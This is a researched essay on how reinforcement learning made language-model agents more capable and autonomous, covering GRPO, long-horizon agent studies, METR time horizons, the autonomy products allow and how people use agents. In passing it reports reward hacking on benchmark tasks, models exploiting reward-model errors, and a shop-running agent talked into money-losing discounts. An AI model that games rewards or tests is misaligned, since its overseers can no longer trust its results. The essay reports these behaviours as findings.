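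Critics may see this kind of forecast as technological determinism, the belief that technology develops inevitably and shapes society as it does so. They argue that if progress is inevitable, nobody is accountable for it and there is little reason to regulate or stop it. They also argue that determinism draws attention to the technology and away from the social conditions that help cause harm.

Chan and colleagues agreed that determinism is dangerous but denied that their work depended on it. A person can campaign to ban a kind of system while also studying how to reduce its harms in case the campaign fails. They conceded that such research might encourage deployment or make it seem inevitable, and recommended careful framing to avoid this.

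Their reply is convincing on accountability. Most of the pressures they described are human choices about money, war, status and law, and people can choose differently. The forecast is easier to criticize, because it gives less attention to pressures in the other direction, such as customers who insist on reliability or companies that fear lawsuits. In the cooling trials, the facility managers set many of the limits and expected results within weeks. Industrial customers could slow deployment in this way because they bore the consequences of failure and had the power to refuse. Users of a social media feed have much less say over the algorithm that selects it.

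## How did reinforcement learning on language models lower the barriers?

AutoGPT could work without supervision in an open-ended environment, but nobody had trained the model behind it by trial and error on whole tasks. Over the next three years, companies and academic researchers added that training in stages.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on RL, explain why researchers largely abandoned RL for models that learn from human text. RL had not moved beyond problems with a simulator and a precise reward. The text-trained models could handle far more kinds of task, but they could not discover things for themselves as earlier RL programs had. RL on language models was an attempt to combine that range with the ability to make discoveries.

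### From single replies to whole tasks

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. This pretraining teaches it a lot about how people do things, such as how a programmer usually tracks down a bug, but doesn't reward it for fixing one.

RL from human feedback came next. People compare replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which replies they prefer. RL then trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). In each episode, the model received one prompt, wrote one reply and got one score. Training also penalised the model for drifting too far from how it wrote before, because it could otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's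 mistakes.

This kind of training has almost no planning horizon. Like the contextual bandit that picks an advertisement, the model gets no extra reward for making the user's next five questions easier to answer.

The next stage replaced the reward model with a verifiable reward, which is computed by an automatic check. The best-known early examples were OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. DeepSeek first built a version called R1-Zero. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1-Zero was not trained to imitate worked examples. It earned reward when its answer matched the known one or its code ran correctly, and when it used the required format.

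*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero reasoned well but wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore alternated imitation with RL when training the full R1. The model first imitated a few thousand readable examples, then practised through RL on problems with automatic checks. It then imitated a wider range of writing and went through a second round of RL that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

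A model like R1 can write thousands of words before it answers, so an early idea may not prove useful until much later, but nothing outside the model responds while it writes. In agentic RL, the model runs a command, reads the output and decides what to do next, perhaps hundreds of times, before a check scores the result. Training adjusts the probabilities of the text the model wrote and uses the tools' output only as context.

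### How GRPO works

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a critic, a second network that estimates how well an attempt is going. The critic is usually about as large as the model itself, and it is hard to train when the only score arrives at the end. GRPO does without one by comparing attempts at the same task:

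1. The model makes a group of attempts.
2. A check gives each attempt a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the attempt's advantage.
4. Every token that the model wrote during an attempt receives that attempt's advantage.
5. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, within limits that prevent any single update from changing the model too much.

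In symbols, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its reward and r is the list of rewards for the whole group.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts to fix a bug, and two succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. If a successful attempt took 40 steps, the step that found the bug gets 1.73, and so does a step that opened the wrong file. Every step in a failed attempt gets −0.58, even if only the last command was wrong.

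Comparing attempts helps only a little in telling useful steps from pointless ones. Suppose both successes and three of the failures ran a test that exposed the bug. The advantages for running the test add up to 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about 1.73. If both successes and only one failure happened to list the same folder twice, the advantages for that pointless step add up to about 2.89, so training encourages it more than the useful test.

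Credit assignment means working out which actions deserve credit for a result. An action can coincide with success by chance, but such coincidences tend to cancel out over many attempts, and DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to that prompt. But attempts at long tasks take a lot of computation, and each contains more steps that could coincide with success by chance.

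A model trained with GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward, because no attempt is better or worse than the mean. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, about 92% of groups of eight will contain only failures.

Because the advantage is uniform across steps, the first step of an attempt gets as much credit as the last, as if the discount factor γ were 1. The planning horizon therefore covers the whole task but nothing after it. A coding agent trained this way gets no reward for writing code that will be easy to maintain next year unless the check measures maintainability.

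### What long-horizon training achieved in 2026

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained small language models to plan trips. The models had six tools for searching a local database of flights, accommodation and other information. A plan counted as a success only if it met every requirement, including the budget, the traveller's preferences and common sense. The researchers first had each model imitate 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model, with about nine tool calls each. They then trained the models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on about 1,000 new requests, with eight attempts per request.

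The largest model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), succeeded on 0.1% of test requests at the start, 19.7% after imitation and 62.8% after RL. Imitation made RL practical by making it much more likely that a group of attempts would include a success. If every request were equally hard, a group of eight attempts would include at least one success less than 1% of the time before imitation and about 83% of the time after it.

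Wu and colleagues also compared rewards. Rewarding only complete success was never the best choice, and they conclude that such feedback is not enough for long tasks. That conclusion seems too strong, since this reward came within about three percentage points of the best one for every model size. The difficulty of the training tasks mattered more. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 25.9% when trained only on hard requests and 49.9% when trained on a mixture of difficulties.

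In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale, training a model with 122 billion parameters to do programming and system administration by typing commands. Some attempts involved more than 300 tool calls. Each attempt ran in its own sandbox, an isolated computer that the training software creates and then deletes. The reward was the number of automatic checks the attempt passed, divided by 20, so partly finished work still earned some reward. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that the researchers kept out of training, the model solved 43.8% at the start, 49.4% after imitation and 64.0% after RL.

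The final figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers tested the model on the same benchmark every ten training steps and reported the best version. Almost all the improvement from RL was on tasks of medium difficulty, where success rose from 58% to 78%. On the hardest tasks it rose only from 30% to 33%. After RL, the model also took about three times as many turns per task as it had after imitation training.

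In an earlier run, Yang and colleagues rewarded only complete success, and the model never caught up with the version trained by imitation. The result is weak evidence against all-or-nothing rewards, because that run also used different tasks, skipped the imitation stage and began with an untrained critic.

Yang and colleagues used PPO with a critic, which allowed the model to learn from a single attempt at each task. The critic learned to predict the final score from an unfinished attempt. The advantage of a step is roughly the final score minus the score the critic predicted before that step. Suppose an attempt ends with a score of 0.5, and the critic predicted 0.2 until the model found the bug and 0.5 afterwards. The steps up to and including the discovery each get an advantage of 0.3, and the later steps get 0. This is more precise than GRPO, though a useless early step still gets the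 same credit as the discovery. It also requires a good critic, and at first the untrained critic made the estimates noisier than they would have been without one.

Other researchers kept the groups and tried to divide the credit better. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer difficult questions by searching a large collection of documents. When an attempt became too long for the model to process, the model summarised it and cited the earlier turns that had mattered. The algorithm gave extra credit to turns cited in several successful attempts and no failed ones, and extra blame to turns cited repeatedly but only in failed attempts.

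A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 47.0% of the test questions correctly, compared with 33.3% for ordinary GRPO. Part of the gain came from summarising, since a method that summarised but spread the credit evenly reached 36.9%. A version that cited turns at random reached 38.6%, so the model's own choice of turns seems to have helped. The test had only 83 questions, although the researchers averaged the main results over three runs.

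| Study and model size | Task | At the start | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 7 billion | Planning trips | 0.1% | 19.7% | 62.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, 122 billion | Working at a command line | 43.8% | 49.4% | 64.0% |
| Yin and colleagues, 32 billion | Searching documents | 10.8% | No such stage | 33.3% with GRPO, 47.0% with Self-Credit |

Better credit assignment cannot help if none of the attempts contains the right behaviour. Rong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SERO*, addressed this in a text-based simulation of household tasks. They reset the simulator to a point the model had reached in a failed attempt and had an expert program finish the task from there. The model then learned from the expert's actions as well as its own. Adding this to one RL algorithm raised success on unfamiliar tasks from 76.3% to 87.5%, but adding it to a stronger one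 raised success only from 90.9% to 91.4%. The method also needs an expert and an environment that researchers can rewind, and they usually can't rewind a live website or a customer's computer.

In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) instead had the environment give hints during training, first about what to do next and later about the current situation. This improved results by about 2.8 percentage points on average. But some models became less likely to notice that a request lacked essential information, perhaps because they had learned to follow whatever guidance the environment gave.

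### Which barriers came down?

Of the barriers, the shortage of experience eased the most. A cooling program had only one building to learn from, whereas Yang and colleagues collected 512 attempts for every training step. A sandbox for command-line work also runs real software, so it is much closer to the real environment than a simulated robot is to a real one. Each batch of attempts still took hundreds of hours of sandbox time.

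Sandboxes also make exploration safe, since a model that deletes the wrong files affects only a temporary computer. The same command can do permanent damage on a customer's machine, but training does not teach the model to avoid such mistakes unless the checks penalise them.

Pretraining made exploration more efficient. A model can type almost any text as a command, so one that began by typing at random would almost never fix a bug. A pretrained model mostly tries things that a person might try. Wu and colleagues found that their smallest model did better with an algorithm that encouraged more varied attempts, improving from 30.1% to 37.5%. Their largest model did better with plain GRPO, which they take as a sign that stronger models already explore well.

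Pretraining also reduced the work of adapting RL to each new use. Every cooling plant had needed its own engineering project, while one language model can attempt many kinds of task. Further training can weaken this advantage. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the reward that produced the best trip planner also lowered the model's average accuracy on general knowledge questions from 41.9% to 36.7%. A reward with less detailed feedback avoided this loss.

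Time limits matter less for software agents, which can usually take several seconds to make a decision. Unreliable environments remain a problem. The trip planners coped when up to 5% of tool calls failed during training but did noticeably worse at 10%. Many real services also fail in ways harder to recognise than an error message.

Tests made rewards much easier to specify, because programmers already write tests to find out whether software works. But a test can be wrong or easy to cheat. Yang and colleagues had another language model audit 15,000 synthetic tasks, and at one stage it rejected 5,847 and accepted only 5,902 outright. Reasons for rejection included requirements the agent could not have known about, solutions that took a shortcut, and checks too weak to show that the agent had done the job. The researchers repaired many tasks and audited them again.

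### Rewards for work that no automatic check can judge

The tasks in these studies all had answers or requirements that researchers could specify in advance. Yin and colleagues did use a language model as a judge, but only to check whether two answers meant the same thing. A test can establish that a program gives the right output, but no comparable check exists for whether a business plan is wise, a letter to a grieving customer is tactful, or a research question is worth asking.

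Developers can have people, or a model that imitates their preferences, judge such work. Silver and Sutton object that this limits a system to strategies its judges already appreciate. They distinguish human prejudgement, where an expert rates an action before anyone knows its consequences, from grounded rewards, which measure the consequences. An expert who rates a cake recipe is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty provides a grounded reward. A language tutor could similarly learn from its students' exam results, and a health assistant from its users' sleep and heart rate.

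Grounded rewards would extend RL to more kinds of work, but they bring back difficulties that tests avoided. Exam results, for example, arrive after months and depend on much besides the tutor. A grounded reward can also be accurate about what happened and still be a poor measure of what people want. Silver and Sutton's list of signals includes likes, visits and profit, which are the kind of rewards that recommenders and the lender's five-year system optimize for.

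Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this objection. They suggest a reward function that selects and combines signals to suit each user's goal. Users could correct it by reporting how satisfied they are, so a small amount of human feedback would guide a large amount of learning. This could fix a badly chosen signal, such as a fitness assistant's reliance on step counts alone. The proposal is less convincing when the system can influence the feedback, because a user whose expectations it has lowered may report being satisfied.

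Silver and Sutton want to remove the limit set by human judgement, but an overseer's judgement can also be a safeguard. The MONA method relies on it to stop a model from being rewarded for a hidden plan. Whether the limit or the safeguard matters more depends on the task. Outcomes are a reasonable guide when a computer can check a proof completely, but we can learn little from a lender's profits about how it treated its customers.

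### Where does the agency come from?

These systems' ability to pursue a goal over many steps could come from RL, pretraining on human text, or the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools. The source matters because Chan and colleagues used RL systems as their example, and researchers who watch only for RL could miss agents that arise in other ways.

Wu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both found in their experiments that RL added more than imitation did. In the trip-planning study, the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on only 0.1% of requests before further training, even with its tools. Larger models can do much better without further training, but this does not show what pretraining achieves alone. Yang and colleagues started from a released version of Qwen, whose developers had probably already trained it to act as an agent.

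The argument for pretraining is that RL can only reward behaviour that appears in the model's attempts, as Rong and colleagues emphasise, and at first that behaviour comes from human text. Model size also made a large difference. With the same reward and training requests, the trip planner reached 33.1% with 1.5 billion parameters and 62.8% with 7 billion.

RL can also take a model beyond what people have written, because each round of training changes what the model tries next. AlphaProof, a program from Google DeepMind, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more through trial and error. Silver and Sutton report that it learned to prove theorems in a way quite unlike human mathematicians.

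Models can also improve at long tasks by imitating a stronger model, which complicates the case for RL. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 2,852 long attempts by a stronger model and did no RL themselves. The attempts averaged about 53 turns and included exploring, checking results and changing plans. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose by about 14 percentage points, nearly as much as RL added on the benchmark's next version in the study by Yang and colleagues. However, the stronger model came from DeepSeek, which has used RL for years, so the trained model may have copied behaviour that the stronger model had learned through RL.

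The software around a model can affect its performance as much as training does. In results listed by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 54.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a simple general-purpose program and 77.3% with OpenAI's own Codex software. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63.8% with the general-purpose program and 70.1% with Claude Code. The higher figures come from public leaderboards and may reflect different limits on time or computing. OpenAI may also have trained its model to work with Codex, in which case training accounts for some of the difference.

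Pretraining, RL on whole tasks, and the software around a model depend on one another, so it makes little sense to assign each a fixed share of the model's agency. But they seem to contribute to different characteristics of agency. Pretraining helps most with underspecification, because a model that knows how people usually do a task needs fewer instructions. RL on whole tasks strengthens goal-directedness and persistence. Directness of impact comes almost entirely from the software and permissions that people give the model.

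### Do agents with frozen weights still count as RL systems?

Developers usually freeze a language model before release, so its weights, or parameters, stay the same however many tasks it does. This differs from how many people picture an RL system, as one that keeps learning while it works, like the cooling program that Luo and colleagues retrained every day. Silver and Sutton criticise the short episodes in which language models typically work, because little or nothing carries over from one to the next. They want agents to have continuous "streams" of experience and adapt over months or years.

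Freezing the weights does not by itself separate these agents from earlier RL systems. AlphaGo's networks did not change during its match against Lee Sedol, and Facebook's notification policy stayed fixed between daily updates. If "RL system" refers to how developers trained a system, a frozen model trained by RL is one.

Silver and Sutton define an RL algorithm more broadly, as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error. This learning can change the model's weights or happen "in-context", from feedback the model reads during a task. A coding agent that runs a test, reads the error and tries something else is learning in this sense. Zou and colleagues gave their model research tasks, each with a 12-hour budget, and found that it continued experimenting after its first solution, used the results to refine its methods and kept the changes that worked.

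Under the broader definition, the model in that example would count as an RL system because of how it behaves in use, even though Zou and colleagues had trained it by imitation. AutoGPT would probably count as well. It is clearer to ask separately whether developers trained a system by RL and whether it adapts while it works. Today's agents can be trained by RL and also adapt during a task, but what they learn during the task is lost when it ends unless the software saves it, for example as notes for the next session.

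Freezing a model also makes it easier to oversee, because it remains the network that the auditors tested. But new tools, instructions or saved notes can still change what that network does.

Continual learning, in which a system keeps updating its weights after release, would remove that protection and could also lengthen the planning horizon. A coding agent's reward usually depends on one task, so its training gives it little incentive to influence what its user will want next month. The health assistant that Silver and Sutton imagine would earn rewards from the same person over many months. Its incentives would resemble those of a long-horizon recommender, but it could take a much wider range of actions.

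## How far do such systems now work without people?

An agent may be able to finish a task alone but lack permission to do so, and people who give it permission may still watch it work. Tests show what agents can do, product documentation shows what developers let them do, and usage records show what people leave to them. These sources give very different answers about how far agents work without people.

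### How METR measures capability

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, is the best-known measure of what models can do alone. For much of 2026, METR estimated it from 228 tasks, which take skilled people anything from a second to about 30 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes one that takes about eight hours, in which a programmer has to speed up software for simulating trades by writing code for graphics chips. METR estimates a model's time horizon as follows:

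1. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The model, equipped with tools, makes six attempts at each task. Reviewers look for attempts that passed through reward hacking, and METR corrects their scores.
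3. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which it crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points imply a β of about 0.58, at which the model would complete about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. That last figure is too rough to take literally, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. But it illustrates why the 50% horizon is little help to someone who needs an agent to be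 reliable without supervision.

The shape of the curve somewhat exaggerates the difference between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that results on very easy tasks strongly influence the fit and tend to make the curve too shallow. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.5, its horizons would be 188 minutes at 50% and 54 minutes at 80%.

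An agent with a 50% success rate may also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who has learned which tasks an agent can handle may therefore be able to delegate more safely than its time horizon suggests.

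### From four minutes to 27 hours

The table shows how METR's estimates have grown. The figures for the first four models come from METR's enlarged set of tasks, so they differ slightly from its original estimates, including the one given above for Opus 4.5.

| Model | Date | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
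| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours | Too uncertain to be useful |
| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | New, harder tasks |

The intervals widened because METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to around 8 or 20 hours. *AI can do the work*, a newsletter article from May 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours, the length above which METR considered its measurements unreliable.

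Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks off work to do one.

Kinniment and colleagues used new, harder tasks for the November 2026 update and found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling every seven months. From GPT-4 to the best public models of November 2026, the time horizon grew about 400-fold, doubling roughly every five months. This comparison is rough because the tasks changed over that period.

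The rate of growth is more certain than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as two people typically differ, every time horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, up or down. METR also ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length. Accounting for them raised the time horizons by 28–47%, since people who gave up might have needed much longer to finish.

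A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for models than two-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 was in this easier range. Since then, each doubling has required a larger gain in ability.

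### Work that is harder to score

METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. Much real work depends on other people or on earlier decisions, and colleagues may disagree about whether it was done well. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and their success rates dropped substantially when reviewers considered the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

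The November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rated the test design of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The uneven progress fits the fact that RL is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer.

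METR has also tested whether agents can keep improving something people have already worked on for a long time. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model the fastest. Over about two years, 82 improvements cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, worth around $2,500, to make training 1% faster. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026.

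According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best results were improvements of about 1.5% by Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1% by GPT-5.5. Apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation. METR also calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget up to which the model gets better value than people do. The highest was $3,300. Beyond that, the agent kept spending, but people would have achieved more with the money. These models are several months old, and METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. Still, the result suggests that an agent given more time won't necessarily keep making progress.

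### Research inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can measure how agents perform on tasks that their own staff need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

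A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two October figures with the geometric mean of each range's endpoints as the task length, gives 50% success at a little over two hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. These estimates are approximate, but far below METR's 27 hours.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses such data to argue that popular charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He estimates that agents at Google can complete tasks of about nine minutes with 80% reliability, based on data the company published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

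Much of this difference may come from different ways of measuring a task's length. METR times skilled people who are new to the project. Naam notes that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as 27 hours could then take an OpenAI researcher less than three hours, which is close to the length at which OpenAI's agents succeed half the time. At 80% reliability, though, OpenAI's agents still do about three times worse than the benchmarks imply, even after adjusting for a factor of ten. Naam is right that METR's hours should not be read as hours of an experienced employee's work, but the two sets of measurements conflict less than they seem to.

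Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents can reliably complete grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. OpenAI's figures may understate the improvement, because researchers may give models harder tasks of the same length as the models get better. OpenAI warns that such changes could affect its results.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring a model's training, 35% when launching it, and 25% when writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks complete may contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

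### What developers permit

Staufer and colleagues recorded how much autonomy developers gave the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index. They used the five levels that Feng and colleagues proposed, from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user can only watch or stop it.

| Type of product | Products | Usual level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1–3 |
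| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 |
| Business agents, during design | 13 | 1–2 |
| Business agents, once running | The same 13 | 3–5 |

A chat assistant typically carries out one set of actions, then waits for the user's next message. But within the same product, an ordinary conversation may be at autonomy level 1, while a "deep research" feature that searches the web and writes a report may be anywhere from level 3 to 5.

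Browser agents have much more freedom. Once a user gives Perplexity's Comet a task, it works through web pages without pausing for approval, and the user has little chance to redirect it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent can also act on websites, but it asks before sensitive steps such as making a payment.

People make important decisions about a business agent before it starts. An employee uses a visual editor to choose what will trigger the agent, which actions it can take and which of them need approval. An event such as a new email can then start the agent with nobody present. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but customers can let agents run in the background without approval.

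These agents' permissions don't closely match the harm the agents could do. Command-line coding agents usually ask before editing a file, even though the user could often restore it. Comet acts on other people's websites, whose owners have not agreed to deal with an agent. Four products require approval for high-risk browser steps, such as logging in or paying. Another four have no documented way to stop an agent, even though it can run on its own.

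Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not test how the products behaved, so some products may have controls that their developers never documented. The Index describes products as of the end of 2025, and newer ones may have different defaults. But it shows that by then the public could use agents that needed no approval for most of their actions.

### What people leave to agents

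The most detailed evidence on how long people let such systems work alone comes from a February 2026 Anthropic study, which measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling slightly.

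Users gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it around 750 times did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks.

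Anthropic's researchers concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. One piece of evidence is that the longest stretches of autonomous work grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' trust, their choice of tasks and product improvements all contributed. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

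This evidence is only suggestive. The staff had better models by December, so they may have intervened less because the agents needed less help. Users who interrupt an agent may also have information about the project that the agent lacks.

The researchers also examined almost a million tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

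Several limitations affect these figures:

- Claude classified the tool calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats 73% as an upper bound. On the other hand, customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot observe it.
- An agent that makes hundreds of small edits counts hundreds of times, so long coding tasks have a large influence on the results.
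- Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests, and Anthropic could not always distinguish them from real work.
- The data cover only one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. No other field accounted for more than a few percent.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100.

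People who knew more about the task left more of the work to the agent. A message from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and experts' sessions were more likely to succeed. People in these sessions therefore don't seem to delegate mainly to avoid thinking about the task. Someone who understands a problem can give clearer instructions and recognise a bad result.

The study left out sessions that ran without a user present, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity. Agents are most likely to work alone in those sessions, so the figures describe how people collaborate with agents but can't establish how common unattended work is.

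A more recent but unusual example comes from OpenAI, whose staff are among the heaviest users of agents. An article about OpenAI's figures on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that agent work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent workdays" a day. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous work as a workday, so each researcher's agents worked about 46 hours a day in total. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16, which is too many for one person to follow every step.

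But the researchers have not handed the research over to agents. They told OpenAI that people had come up with most of the main ideas behind its latest models, although some pretraining researchers had developed ideas with an agent. They also thought they were better than agents at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and writing, though one doubted that this advantage would last long.

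METR found a similar division of labour when it examined Anthropic's research from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's staff told METR that research advanced mainly through people working with AI, and that fully autonomous work contributed less. METR saw signs that this contribution would soon grow. It also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that agents can greatly affect a company's work without replacing the people who direct it.

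### An AI system that ran a shop

Most agents stop when they finish a task. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs gave a version of Claude an open-ended job instead, running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent decided what to stock, set prices, searched for suppliers and answered customers' messages. It could not do physical work, so people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

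The business started with about $1,000 and ended the month with less than $800. The agent found suppliers for unusual requests but was bad at making money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and customers easily persuaded it to give discounts. It offered a special discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools for tracking stock and costs. It also added another AI agent as manager and opened shops in New York and London. The business mostly stopped losing money, but people still handled the goods and sometimes had to help the agents deal with customers.

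The models, tools and procedures all contributed to the improvement, so it is hard to tell how much better the models had become at running a business. The customers were also unusual, because many enjoyed trying to trick the agent. Even so, the first trial exposed a weakness that short tasks can hide. A discount can satisfy the customer who asked for it while the shop loses money overall, and the agent did not reliably learn from such mistakes.

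### The four conditions in December 2026

In 2023, Chan and colleagues wrote that the systems they had in mind had not yet been widely deployed to the public. Their example was a system trained by reinforcement learning to act in an open-ended environment, with a long planning horizon and no human intervention. Some of these conditions are now much more common than others.

RL training is now standard for leading language models and has driven much of their progress in coding and mathematics. Through these models, many products also depend on RL, even though their developers may never have trained a model. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their Index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

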